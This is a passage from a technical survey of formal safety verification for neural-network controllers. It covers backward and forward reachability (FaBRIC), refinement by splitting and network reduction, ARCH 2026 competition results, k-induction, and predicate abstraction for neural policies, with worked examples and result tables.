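| Unicycle | 500 | 4,981 s; 1,700 | 55 s; 151 | 125 s; 42 |
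| Unicycle | 1,000 | 4,740 s; 1,820 | 101 s; 151 | 1,611 s; 42 |
| Attitude | 32 | 1,872 s; 373,000 | 78 s; 25,700 | 1,166 s; 125 |
| Attitude | 64 | 1,903 s; 373,000 | 91 s; 25,700 | 1,060 s; 125 |
| Attitude | 128 | 2,257 s; 373,000 | 146 s; 25,700 | 627 s; 125 |

On the attitude system, the refined set is almost 3,000 times smaller in volume than HyBReach-MILP's, which makes the sides of the six-dimensional box about 3.8 times shorter on average. The improvement is still decisive, because HyBReach-MILP's box fills 63% of the search domain and could hardly prove anything. Part of the difference comes from the 900-second limit on each solver call. HyBReach-MILP often reached this limit, and the experiment then used the bound the solver had found by then. On TORA, which is easy, HyBReach-MILP was faster, and its sets were slightly tighter than DRiPy's unrefined sets.

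All these sets are single boxes, although the true region is usually neither convex nor connected. Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, use a union of smaller sets. Their program bounds the network over a piece of the input space, then discards the piece if no input in it can reach the target and accepts it if every input does. Otherwise it usually splits the piece where doing so should improve the bounds most. A single run thus gives both an over-approximation and an under-approximation. The method needs networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials, so it does not apply directly to a ReLU controller. Its largest control example was a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah, but the guarantee covers only a linearised model of the closed loop. They checked the connection to the actual simulator by experiment.

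### FaBRIC: forward from the start, backward from the unsafe set

Akinwande and colleagues combine DRiPy with a forward method in a strategy called FaBRIC (Forward and Backward Reachability Integration for Certification). It divides the T steps of the time limit into F forward steps from the initial set and B backward steps from the unsafe set A, with F + B = T. The forward part gives an over-approximation of the reachable states at each step up to F. The backward part gives an over-approximation U of all states that may enter A within B steps, including A itself. The system is safe up to step T if

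- no forward set up to step F intersects A, and
- the forward set at step F does not intersect U.

To see why, suppose a run first enters A at step F + b, where b is between 1 and B. At step F, the run is in a state from which it may enter A in b steps. That state belongs to both the forward set and U, which the second condition rules out. The main advantage is that neither analysis has to cover the full time limit.

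The strategy uses more forward than backward steps because k backward steps usually take more computation than k forward ones. Each backward problem contains the forward problem and adds a search over the starting states. In all the experiments, F was at least 0.75T. TORA's 20 steps were split into 15 forward and 5 backward, the unicycle's 50 into 47 and 3, and the attitude system's 10 into 8 and 2. Akinwande and colleagues chose these splits by hand and leave an automatic choice to future work.

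Keeping B small may also help because, when a controller brings states together, the sets computed backward from the unsafe states grow with each step. If the loop halves x in every step, the states that reach an unsafe interval of width 1 in five steps form an interval of width 32, even if the calculation is exact.

FaBRIC proves that the system reaches its goal by checking that the forward set at step F lies inside an under-approximation of the goal's must-predecessors. The experiments compared three new ways of finding such an under-approximation, all starting from the over-approximating box. SHARP shrinks the box towards its centre. CRISP samples points in the box, keeps those that lead to the goal and fits a box inside their convex hull. CLEAN searches for the largest box that contains none of the failed samples. A forward analysis must then confirm that the whole candidate box leads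 to the target. The baseline was BURNS, an older method that Akinwande and colleagues reimplemented. The table gives times and volumes for five backward steps, with volumes in units of 0.0001.

| System | Neurons per hidden layer | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 50 | 33 s; 6.35 | 6.6 s; 0.19 | 8.5 s; 3.82 | 6.8 s; 0.02 |
| TORA | 100 | 33 s; 6.35 | 6.7 s; 0.19 | 8.8 s; 3.82 | 6.8 s; 0.02 |
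| TORA | 200 | 66 s; 4.70 | 11 s; 0.77 | 14 s; 3.84 | 10 s; 0.02 |
| Unicycle | 250 | 606 s; no set | 158 s; 58.8 | 137 s; 194 | 50 s; 167 |
| Unicycle | 500 | 1,524 s; no set | 126 s; 58.9 | 117 s; 343 | 36 s; 147 |
| Unicycle | 1,000 | 1,001 s; no set | 219 s; 58.5 | 191 s; 85.9 | 73 s; 161 |
| Attitude | 32 | 558 s; no set | 18,041 s; 1.31 | 5,297 s; 6.86 | 13,828 s; 4.05 |
| Attitude | 64 | failed | 18,528 s; 1.31 | 5,724 s; 6.68 | 14,280 s; 4.47 |
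| Attitude | 128 | failed | 17,834 s; 1.31 | 5,401 s; 6.83 | 13,455 s; 4.05 |

BURNS found the largest sets on TORA but none on the harder systems. On the attitude system, it had to search the whole six-dimensional domain for suitable points, and it ran out of memory beyond 50 million samples. The new methods sample only from the over-approximating box, which is far smaller. They always found a set, but on the attitude system this took between one and a half and five hours, and the best box had a volume of less than 0.001, compared with 1 for the goal set.

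The last experiment compared the complete FaBRIC strategy with forward analysis alone. One forward run proves both that the system avoids A and that it reaches the goal, while FaBRIC needs a separate run for each.

| System | Neurons per hidden layer | Forward only, both properties | FaBRIC, safety | FaBRIC, goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 50 | 2.0 s | 6.4 s | 10.9 s |
| TORA | 100 | 2.2 s | 6.6 s | 10.1 s |
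| TORA | 200 | 3.3 s | 8.9 s | 16.7 s |
| Unicycle | 250 | 1,303 s | 292 s | 281 s |
| Unicycle | 500 | 1,158 s | 260 s | 261 s |
| Unicycle | 1,000 | 2,928 s | 409 s | 385 s |
| Attitude | 32 | 6,980 s | 4,001 s | 8,365 s |
| Attitude | 64 | 5,823 s | 3,459 s | 7,350 s |
| Attitude | 128 | 7,223 s | 4,182 s | 10,659 s |

For safety alone, FaBRIC was about three times slower than forward analysis alone on TORA, 4.5 to 7 times faster on the unicycle and 1.7 times faster on the attitude system. If we need both properties and add the times of the two FaBRIC runs, FaBRIC is still more than twice as fast on the unicycle but takes about twice as long on the attitude system. Forward analysis alone succeeded in all nine cases, so FaBRIC saved time in some cases but proved nothing that forward analysis could not.

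The unicycle result is surprising because FaBRIC computes only three of the 50 steps backward. If the forward-only run handled the first 47 steps as FaBRIC does, the last three must have taken more than 1,000 of its 1,303 seconds. FaBRIC's forward part joins the steps into four groups of ten and one of seven. Joined problems become harder with each added step, so much of the speedup may come from the shorter last group. A different grouping might then speed up the forward method too.

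The paper lists the unicycle's search domain with speeds between −1 and 1, although the car starts at about 1.5. If these numbers are correct, the backward part is valid only if the car has slowed enough to be within the domain by step 47 and stays there. This is plausible, since the goal requires a speed between −0.5 and 0.5, but it has to be proved.

### How this differs from PDR

PDR also works in both directions, but it alternates between them throughout the search. It works backward from one bad state at a time, treated as a proof obligation, and uses the forward facts in its frames to decide whether that state needs further attention. FaBRIC runs the two analyses separately, compares the resulting sets at step F, and returns "unknown" if they overlap. The strategy has no step that checks whether the system can actually reach the overlap and uses the answer to improve the sets.

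The three-variable system from the PDR example shows how this can make the safety test fail. Its updates are x′ = x/2 + 0.1·ReLU(y) and y′ = y/2, z is irrelevant here, and a state is unsafe if x ≥ 2. Suppose the search domain allows x and y between −100 and 100. The state x = −16, y = 100 leads to x = 2, so the box of may-predecessors extends from x = −16 to x = 100 and contains every y in the domain. It therefore contains the initial states, and the safety test fails after one backward step. Refinement doesn't help, because x = −16, y = 100 is a real predecessor of an unsafe state and has to stay in the box.

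The box omits the fact that y never gets that large. PDR derives this from the first bad state it examines, as the lemma y ≤ 10. With this limit on y, the smallest x that has an unsafe successor is 2, which is itself unsafe, so there is nothing left to search. The lemma also holds at every later step, whereas each of FaBRIC's forward sets describes only one step. A natural improvement would be to use forward results to restrict the backward search domain. Akinwande and colleagues mention recent work that combines the two directions to refine the domain, but only for linear plants.

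Backward sets have one advantage over PDR's lemmas, which a larger initial set can make false. The may-predecessors of an obstacle depend only on the plant, the controller and the search domain, so an engineer can compute them once and compare them with any number of initial sets.

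## Spending precision only where the property is in doubt

A safety proof often fails because of a small part of the analysis. A verifier can therefore start with a rough enclosure and add precision only where that enclosure touches the unsafe set:

1. Enclose the reachable states at the current precision.
2. Compare the enclosure with the unsafe set. If they do not overlap, the proof is complete.
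3. If they overlap, make part of the analysis more precise and return to step 1.

A verifier can add precision by splitting the set of states, treating the two linear pieces of a ReLU function separately, approximating some neurons more closely, or restoring neurons to a simplified network. In each case the property determines when refinement stops, but it often has little influence on where precision is added.

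### Splitting the initial set

Splitting the initial set can make a fast but imprecise method precise enough to prove a safety property. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, tested this on a plant with two state variables over five control steps. Without splitting, their analysis took 0.63 seconds and could not prove the property. The excess area of its boxes was 848 times the area of the smallest boxes around simulated states. With the initial set divided into 16 cells, this factor fell to about 20, and the analysis proved the property in 9.87 seconds.

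A uniform grid that splits each of n variables into k parts creates kⁿ separate problems, so the computation grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten parts per variable give 100 problems with two variables, 10,000 with four and a trillion with twelve.

Recursive splitting avoids much of this work by not splitting a part further once it is proved safe. Suppose each of the n variables starts between 0 and 1. From one corner of this box, the system avoids the unsafe set by a margin of 0.01. From any other point, the margin is 0.01 plus the distance from that corner, measured along the variable that differs most. Suppose also that the analysis of a box with sides of length w can underestimate the margin by w.

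A uniform grid can prove the corner safe only if its boxes have sides shorter than 0.01. This requires more than 100 parts per variable, or over 10,000 boxes with two variables and over 100 million with four. A recursive method halves all sides of a box only if the proof for that box fails. The proof succeeds at the first attempt for every box away from the corner, so the method keeps splitting only the corner box, for seven splits in all. With n variables, this takes 1 + 7·2ⁿ analyses, which is 29 for two variables and 113 for four.

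The saving is smaller if the proof is in doubt along a whole face of the box. Suppose the margin is 0.01 plus the value of the first variable, and only the width of that variable's range causes errors. With four variables, halving every side of each undecided box takes about 4.8 million analyses, compared with 15 if only the first variable's side is halved.

The choice of which variable to split therefore matters. Trapiello and colleagues describe earlier methods that choose it using the gradient of the network or the gap between the computed bounds and simulated runs. Their own method carries named symbols through the control loop. It splits the initial variable whose symbol most influences the final set, and uses the symbols for approximation errors to judge whether a bound is good enough. These signals all measure how loose the enclosure is, so they can lead the verifier to split a variable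 that widens the enclosure in a harmless direction. A property-directed rule would instead measure each variable's influence on the safety expression.

Splitting does not work for every method. Schilling and colleagues tested Sherlock, a tool that replaces the network with a polynomial, on a double pendulum with four state variables. Sherlock's enclosure diverged after seven control steps even when they divided each variable's range into 30,000 parts. A full grid at that resolution would have about 8 × 10¹⁷ boxes.

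### Splitting neurons

Branch-and-bound applies the same loop to any problem that a verifier can divide into cases. In a ReLU network, the cases can be the two states of a neuron, on and off. The earlier example with one neuron shows how the property decides whether a split is necessary. In the version with the larger weight, the loop is

x′ = x − 2·ReLU(x + 1), with x between −2 and 2.

A lower line with slope 1 gives the bound x′ ≤ 0, although the true maximum is −1. If the property is x′ ≤ 0.5, this bound proves it and the verifier can stop. If the property is x′ ≤ −0.5, the verifier has to split the neuron. With the neuron off, x is at most −1 and x′ = x. With the neuron on, x is at least −1 and x′ = −x − 2. Both cases give x′ ≤ −1, which proves the property.

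Branch-and-bound works well for a network in isolation, and the leading tools for that problem use it. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) explains that a control loop is harder. The verifier has to advance every subset through the plant's differential equation to the next reading, where each subset may split again. If every subset split once per control step, 50 steps would produce 2⁵⁰ subsets, about 10¹⁵. Many tools for control loops therefore use more expressive sets, such as polynomials in shared variables, which need fewer splits.

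### Tightening chosen neurons

A verifier can also improve the approximation of the network without splitting the set of states. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*, start by approximating every neuron's activation function with a straight line plus an error interval. If the resulting output set overlaps the unsafe set, the algorithm chooses some neurons, raises the degree of their approximating polynomials and repeats the analysis. Each new round reuses the tightest valid bounds from all earlier rounds.

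To choose which neurons to refine, the algorithm multiplies each neuron's approximation error by its sensitivity, which is the effect of a small change in that neuron on the network's outputs. A neuron with an error of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 2 scores 0.2, so it has priority over one with an error of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.1, which scores 0.05. In a test on 50 random networks with 8 to 16 layers (counting activation functions as separate layers), this score gave the tightest output set for 46. Scores based on error or sensitivity alone did worse. Refining a whole layer at once usually worked better than refining individual neurons, partly because one high-degree neuron already makes the whole set more complex.

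The property has only a limited role here because the sensitivity score combines the effects on all outputs into one number, regardless of which output the unsafe set concerns. If a network controls thrust and steering but the property depends almost entirely on thrust, the algorithm may still refine neurons that matter only for steering. Weighting each output by its effect on the safety expression would direct refinement better, much as α-CROWN chooses slopes for a particular bound.

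The method still helped considerably on the quadrotor benchmark. With linear approximations alone, the enclosure grew uncontrollably after a few control steps. The algorithm chose at the start to refine the first activation layer once and kept that choice for all 50 control steps, which was enough for a proof in 296 seconds. POLAR, a tool based on Taylor models, took 1,533 seconds.

### Simplifying the network as far as the property allows

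Network reduction instead starts with a smaller network than the real one. Ladner and Althoff's method finds neurons whose outputs stay close to the same value over the current input set, replaces them with a constant, and adds the possible error to the next layer as an interval.

For example, suppose one neuron's output lies between 0.48 and 0.52, another's lies between 0.50 and 0.54, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Their combined contribution lies between 0.42 and 0.54, so the method can remove both neurons and add that interval to the next layer's input. The reduced network's output set contains every output of the original network, so a safety proof for the reduced network also holds for the original. But the interval no longer depends on the state, so in a control loop the method loses some of the cancellation between state and control input.

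The algorithm begins with a very small network and restores neurons only if the proof fails. In the worst case, it restores the whole original network. The amount of detail it keeps depends on the property, but it chooses which neurons to merge by how similar their outputs are. For one difficult image-recognition problem, the proof succeeded when the network had about 30% of its original neurons.

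A reduced network is useful only if its error bounds are tight enough to prove the property. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have 300 hidden neurons each. An older method reduced them to ten neurons, but the radius of the computed output sets reached 10¹⁷, which made a proof impossible. On one ACAS Xu property, Ladner and Althoff kept 61% of the neurons and cut the verification time from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. Their test also split the input set recursively, which combines well with reduction because a network reduced for one set of inputs remains valid for every subset.

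In a control loop, the input set changes at every step, so the verifier may need a new reduced network each time. Near the end of the quadrotor run, the altitude barely changes, so the researchers enlarged the reachable set at four seconds by a factor of 1.5 and reduced the network for that set. They could use this reduced network in 60% of the remaining control steps and used the full network in the others. The final enclosure was only slightly larger as a result.

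Other reduction methods use the property differently. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) removes ReLU neurons that are certain to stay on or off over the input set. This does not change the network's behaviour on that set, so the reduction is the same for every property. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) merges neurons even when this changes the output, then checks any violation it finds against the original network. If the violation does not occur there, the method splits a merged neuron again.

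*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) gives an example in which the output must not exceed 14. The merged network violates this limit for the input (0, 1), but the original network outputs 9, so the method restores two neurons from one merged neuron. It also keeps lemmas learned from the merged network, which remain valid after refinement. Refining in response to a concrete bad case and reusing earlier lemmas make this method closer to PDR than the others in this section. But both papers analyse a network in isolation, so their lemmas describe cases within one network computation, not states of a plant.

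### The 2026 competition

The 2026 ARCH competition shows how much of this the tools use in practice. It had four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and 12 benchmarks. Some benchmarks have several controllers or starting conditions, and Sasaki and colleagues' result tables cover 23 separate problems. The combined results below exclude immrax, which assumes that the network reacts continuously.

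| Outcome | Number | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Proved by at least one tool | 14 | cruise control, quadrotor, unicycle, single pendulum, attitude control, three TORA controllers, two navigation controllers, one double pendulum, three aircraft encounters |
| Refuted by at least one tool | 7 | airplane, the other double pendulum, five aircraft encounters |
| Undecided for the full initial set | 2 | spacecraft docking, CartPole |

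The aircraft encounters come from VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. The tools used a simplified version of this benchmark with a fixed rule for the pilot's acceleration, although the original problem allows several choices at each step.

Continuous feedback can change the verification result. With it, immrax found a violation for the single pendulum, which the other three tools proved safe when the controller read the state every 0.05 seconds. The immrax result for attitude control is unclear, because the table lists a violation but the text describes a successful proof.

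The benchmarks and hardware were the same as in 2025, and the four tools' verdicts hardly changed. A fifth tool, NNV, took part in 2025 but not in 2026. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach's time fell from 232 to 66 seconds on one TORA problem and from 40 to 14 minutes on the double pendulum after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries.

Most of the reported splits were fixed in advance.

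| Problem | Tool | Parts of the initial set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU controller | CROWN-Reach | 12, uniform | 2.9 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | JuliaReach | 240, preset | 66 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | CROWN-Reach | 225, uniform | 67 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | JuliaReach | 72, preset | 825 s |
| Unicycle | JuliaReach | 21, preset | 7.1 s |
| Single pendulum | JuliaReach | 12, preset but not uniform | 4.1 s |
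| Navigation, standard controller | CROWN-Reach | 640, uniform | 135 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | CORA | recursive, number not given | 412 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | CROWN-Reach | 25, uniform | 22 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | immrax | 225, uniform | 33 s |

CROWN-Reach also used uniform subsets for the quadrotor, 1,024 in all. A person may have chosen these numbers with the property in mind, but the tools did not use a failed proof to decide where to cut. CORA's recursive split is the only reported exception.

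The navigation results also show how much verification depends on the controller. A robot has to avoid an obstacle and arrive in a goal region after six seconds. One controller was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the other, the robust controller, was trained on whole sets of perturbed states. CORA needed 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one, a reduction by a factor of about 180. JuliaReach proved the robust controller safe in 7.6 seconds but could not verify the standard one.

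CROWN-Reach, using a uniform grid, was three times as fast on the standard controller as CORA, using a recursive split. The tools differ in many other ways, so the result does not show that uniform splitting is better. But the pieces of a uniform grid are independent from the start, and CROWN-Reach analyses them in parallel, which can offset the time spent on some unnecessary work.

### Why docking and CartPole remain open

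The nonlinear speed limit that Sasaki and colleagues blame may not be the only reason why spacecraft docking is difficult. The spacecraft starts between 70 and 106 metres from the target along each of two axes, with a velocity between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second along each. Its speed must not exceed

0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

The nearest corner of the initial set is 99 metres from the target, where the speed limit is 0.403 metres per second. The highest initial speed is 0.396 metres per second, only 0.007 below the limit. A spacecraft flying from that corner towards the target at that speed, without using its thrusters, would break the limit after about 11 seconds.

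Most of the initial set has a much larger margin, so recursive splitting looks promising. Sasaki and colleagues report no split for this benchmark. JuliaReach proved the property for half the initial velocities, which fits this explanation, since the smaller range raises the lowest initial margin to about 0.2. Splitting might still fail if the enclosure grows too fast even for small pieces.

In the CartPole benchmark, the proof has to cover ten seconds, or 500 control steps, ten times as many as for the quadrotor. The cart's position and the pole's angle both start between −0.1 and 0.1 and must stay between −0.001 and 0.001 for the last two seconds. The enclosure therefore has to shrink to a hundredth of its initial width in these variables, even though every control step adds some error.

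CORA completed the proof in 227 seconds for an initial set with every side shortened to 40% of its original length, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. Covering the whole initial set with boxes of this size would take three per variable, or 81 boxes. If each took as long as the central one, the full proof would take about five hours. The outer boxes may be harder because the pole starts further from its balanced position.

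### Searching for a violation

If a box contains the start of an unsafe run, splitting it will never prove it safe, so tools also simulate runs to look for a violation. JuliaReach simulated runs starting with every variable at its highest value and found a violation within seven control steps for the airplane and within eighteen for the double pendulum.

Random runs and corner cases are less useful when only a few starting states lead to a violation. A guided search chooses a target state in the unsafe set and adjusts the starting state to bring the run closer to it. *NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) does this for plants with neural controllers. It trains a separate network to approximate sensitivity, which is how a change in the starting state affects the state at a later time. After each simulation, *NExG* measures how far the run is from the target, uses the sensitivity to calculate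 a better starting state and simulates again.

The one-neuron loop x′ = x − ½·ReLU(x + 1) illustrates the calculation, using the exact sensitivity instead of a learned one. Suppose the target is x′ = 0.4 and the search starts at x = −1.5. The neuron is off, so x′ is also −1.5 and changes at the same rate as x. Since x′ is 1.9 below the target, the search adds 1.9 to x and tries x = 0.4. The neuron is now on, and x′ is −0.3, which is 0.7 below the target. Here x′ changes only half as fast as x, so the search adds twice 0.7 to x and tries x = 1.8, which gives x′ = 0.4 exactly.

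With a target of 0.6, the same rule would lead to x = 2.2, outside the initial range from −2 to 2. No permitted start reaches the target in this example, but the failed search does not prove this. In a larger system, a search could fail even though an unsafe run exists, because it used the wrong target or time or started in a region from which its corrections never reach the target. A successful search refutes safety if a rigorous check confirms the simulated run.

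## Proving safety for unlimited time with an invariant

Every proof in the 2026 competition covers a fixed number of control steps. An inductive invariant removes that limit. It is a set I of states that contains every initial state and no unsafe state, and that no step leaves. Only the last condition depends on the network N. It requires that for every state x in I, the next state f(x, N(x)) is also in I. Because this condition covers a single step, a verifier needs only one copy of the network, however long the system runs, and no error carries over from one step to the next. For a plant in continuous time, the verifier must also rule out unsafe states between readings. The drawback is that the condition must hold throughout I, even in states that the system never visits.

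### Where the network's choice decides safety

In many states of an invariant, every control input is safe, so the verifier doesn't need to examine the network there. Suppose a car is closing on another at 10 metres per second, and the car ahead keeps a constant speed. Once a second, a network chooses an acceleration u between −5 (full braking) and 2 metres per second squared. Under full braking from a closing speed v, the gap shrinks by v²/10 metres before the car stops closing. A natural invariant is therefore the set of states in which the gap is larger than v²/10 metres.

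Over the next second, the gap shrinks by 10 + u/2 and the closing speed becomes 10 + u. The next state is in the invariant if

gap > 10 + u/2 + (10 + u)²/10.

The right side is 25.4 for the strongest acceleration, 20 for a constant speed and 10 for full braking.

| Gap at a closing speed of 10 m/s | Accelerations that keep the state in the invariant |
|---|---|
| more than 25.4 m | all |
| between 10 and 25.4 m | only those below a limit, which is about −1.72 at a gap of 16 m |
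| 10 m or less | none, because the state is already outside |

The network's output affects the guarantee only in the middle band. Above that band, any output is acceptable for one second, and below it, no output can restore the guarantee.

This check is fairly easy once someone has an invariant. A program can search for one, or an engineer can take one from control theory.

### k-induction for learned policies

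k-induction avoids the search for an explicit invariant. Besides ruling out a violation after k consecutive safe states, it has to check the first k states of every run. It failed on the three-variable system from the PDR example, but it can work well when the state is a record of recent readings, because after a few steps none of the arbitrary starting values remain in the record.

For example, take the same update x′ = x/2 + 0.1·ReLU(y), but let y be the previous value of x, so that y′ = x. A state is again unsafe if x ≥ 2. Assuming one safe state is not enough for a proof, because the safe state x = 1.9, y = 20 leads to x = 2.95. But in the second of two consecutive safe states, y is the earlier x, so it is below 2. The next x is then below 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, so k = 2 proves the property.

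*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applies this method to networks trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). Their tool, whiRL 2.0, alternates between searching for a violation within k steps of the start and trying to prove the property by k-induction. If neither succeeds, it increases k. Each query contains k copies of the network, and the tool requires consecutive copies to agree on the readings they share.

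One of their test systems, Aurora, controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its neural network reads three statistics for each of its last ten decisions and has one hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons. The researchers proved two liveness properties, which say that something desirable eventually happens. The first is that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if network conditions stay excellent, and its proof needed k = 2 and took a few seconds. The second is that Aurora eventually lowers the rate if data keeps leaving at least twice as fast as it arrives, and its proof needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours.

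Both proofs show more than that Aurora eventually makes the desired decision. The solver ruled out any k consecutive decisions without it, so Aurora raises its rate at least once in every two decisions under the first condition and lowers it at least once in every five under the second.

They also proved that Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streamed video, does not request the highest resolution when downloads are slow and little video is buffered. The proof needed only k = 1 and took about 20 minutes. But the formal version of this safety property covers only cases where the eight most recent pieces of video all took the same time to download, from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, so it excludes connections whose speed varies.

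When k-induction fails, the solver returns a sequence of states that ends in a violation but may not be reachable. PDR would turn a state from that sequence into a proof obligation and look for a lemma that excludes it. whiRL 2.0 only lengthens the sequence, which adds another copy of the network. It has no frames and no generalisation, although users can get an effect similar to generalisation by choosing inputs for it to ignore. In a test on DeepRM, which assigns jobs to computers, the researchers let the inputs for resource use take any value. The solver then proved that, with a queue of identical jobs, DeepRM always ranks starting the second job above waiting, even when no resources are free. Users of whiRL 2.0 have to guess which details are irrelevant, whereas PDR removes them automatically, one at a time.

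### Searching for a bound

whiRL 2.0 can also search for what Amir and colleagues call invariants. The user chooses a quantity, and the tool finds its limit by binary search. For example, Aurora sometimes lowers its rate under excellent conditions, and the researchers wanted to know by how much. If the solver finds that a decrease of 0.5 is possible but a decrease of 1 is not, the tool tries 0.75 next, and continues until it has the limit to the desired precision. This takes a few seconds.

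These bounds hold at every step because they hold for every possible input, not because each step preserves them. In the model of Aurora, every state is a possible initial state, so the only inductive invariant in the usual sense is the set of all states. The search therefore yields facts about a single decision of the network. These facts can serve as lemmas in a longer proof, but they are easier to find than a set that the closed loop never leaves.

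They can also reveal differences that don't show up in the reward. The researchers trained several versions of Aurora to about the same average reward and looked for cases where the network failed to slow down when it should. In some versions, this happened only if the highest recent ratio of data sent to data received was at least twice the lowest. In others, it depended on the absolute size of the ratios.

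*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) uses similar searches during training. After every few rounds, the program measures how far the network is from satisfying each property and adjusts the reward accordingly. Training stops only when the verifier has proved all the properties.

### Predicate abstraction for policies

Predicate abstraction can find a true inductive invariant. As in the version of IC3 that searches over predicates, a list of conditions such as x ≥ 5 divides the states into cells. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) adapts this idea to neural policies that choose from a finite list of actions. Its program connects cell C to cell D if the action the network chooses in some state in C leads to a state in D. The program follows these connections from the cells that contain initial states.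 If it never reaches a cell with an unsafe state, the cells it has reached form an inductive invariant.

Each query concerns one decision, so it contains one copy of the network. But a person had to supply the predicates, which *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes as an important limitation. Too few predicates give large cells, which make the network queries slow, and too many predicates give too many cells.

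In 2023, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated the choice of predicates with counterexample-guided refinement in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Their program starts with no predicates and adds some whenever it finds a path of cells that leads to an unsafe state but that no real run can follow.

A water tank shows how one round works. The level x is a whole number and starts at 0. In each step, a network either fills the tank, which adds 3, or drains it, which subtracts 2. It fills at levels 0 to 3 and, because of a fault in training, at 7. It drains at all other levels. A level of 8 or more is unsafe. Suppose earlier rounds produced the predicates x ≥ 2, x ≥ 5 and x ≥ 8, so the cells are 0–1, 2–4, 5–7 and 8 or more.

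1. The program finds the path "fill, fill, fill" from the cell 0–1 through 2–4 and 5–7 to the unsafe cell. The last connection exists because the network fills at level 7.
2. It checks whether the plant could follow these actions if the network played no part. It could, with levels 0, 3, 6 and 9. (If it could not, the program would add predicates that describe why.)
3. It runs the network on these states. The network fills at 0 and at 3, but it drains at 6, so the path is not a real run.
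4. Level 6 and level 7 are in the same cell, although the network treats them differently. The program separates them with the new predicate x < 7.
5. It also traces this predicate back along the path. The level is below 7 after one fill if x < 4 before it, and after two fills if x < 1, so the program adds these predicates too.

In the next round, level 7 still has the fault, but it now has its own cell, which the program never reaches. From 0, the program reaches only the cells 0, 2–3, 4 and 5–6. Every step from a level in these cells leads to a level in one of them, so together they form an inductive invariant and the proof is complete.

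The program tests only one concrete run in step 3, so it might miss another run that does follow the path. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the method still finds the correct answer after finitely many rounds, because the systems have finitely many states and each round separates at least two states that used to share a cell.

### What refinement could prove

The tests used planning problems with whole-number variables. In the block-stacking problems, a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table. In the 8-puzzle, certain tile positions are unsafe, and in the transport problem, a truck has to cross a bridge with limited capacity. Each network had two hidden layers. Some policies took into account the cost of moves, which can rise when a move fails. The time limit was 12 hours.

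| Problem | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, costs ignored | safe, 9 s | safe, 13 s | safe, 82 s |
| 6 blocks, costs ignored | safe, 255 s | safe, 281 s | safe, 5,934 s |
| 8 blocks, costs ignored | safe, 29,156 s | undecided | undecided |
| 8-puzzle, costs ignored | unsafe, 281 s | safe, 39,868 s | safe, 42,286 s |
| 4 blocks, costs considered | safe, 370 s | safe, 604 s | safe, 25,081 s |
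| 6 blocks, costs considered | safe, 2,413 s | safe, 1,324 s | undecided |
| 8 blocks, costs considered | unsafe, 169 s | undecided | undecided |
| 8-puzzle, costs considered | unsafe, 8,039 s | undecided | undecided |
| Transport | unsafe, 1.3 s | unsafe, 64 s | unsafe, 1.4 s |

The program proved 14 policies safe, found violations in six and left seven undecided. The general model checker nuXmv, given the same networks encoded as ordinary constraints, proved none of the policies safe with any of its algorithms. Its version of IC3 did not finish on any problem. However, nuXmv was sometimes faster at finding violations.

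Much of the program's success came from first exploring the cells that agreed with the unsafe condition on the most predicates. Without this rule, it solved seven fewer problems.

Like PDR, the method uses the unsafe states to direct its search, learns from each failed path, and produces an inductive invariant. Unlike PDR, it has no frames and computes the connections between cells explicitly. A PDR lemma removes a whole region from further consideration, whereas a new predicate only divides existing cells. The researchers put the practical limit at around 80 predicates, although one successful proof used 128. Their refinement also has no step that tries to drop conditions, so a predicate may describe the difference between two particular states rather than the general reason why the network acts differently in them. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety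 Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) returns to the problem of choosing predicates that suit the policy.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to actions with random outcomes. The program computes lower and upper bounds on the worst-case probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, rather than a yes-or-no answer. For one policy with four blocks and 64 neurons per layer, it computed bounds of 0.17 and 0.19 in about two hours.

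It finished 16 of 32 problems within 12 hours. In ten of these 16, the probability was at least 0.95, so the analysis mostly exposed bad policies. For ten of the unfinished problems, the bounds were still 0.1 and 1. Random outcomes make refinement harder because a single path is no longer enough to refute safety. The program may need thousands of paths, all possible from the same initial state, whose probabilities add up to more than the permitted risk. General probabilistic model checkers did much worse, and only one of them solved any problem, a policy with six blocks.

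### Using an invariant from control theory

For many plants, engineers already know an invariant and a control envelope, which specifies the control inputs known to be safe in each state. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced VerSAILLE, a method that reuses this knowledge for neural controllers.

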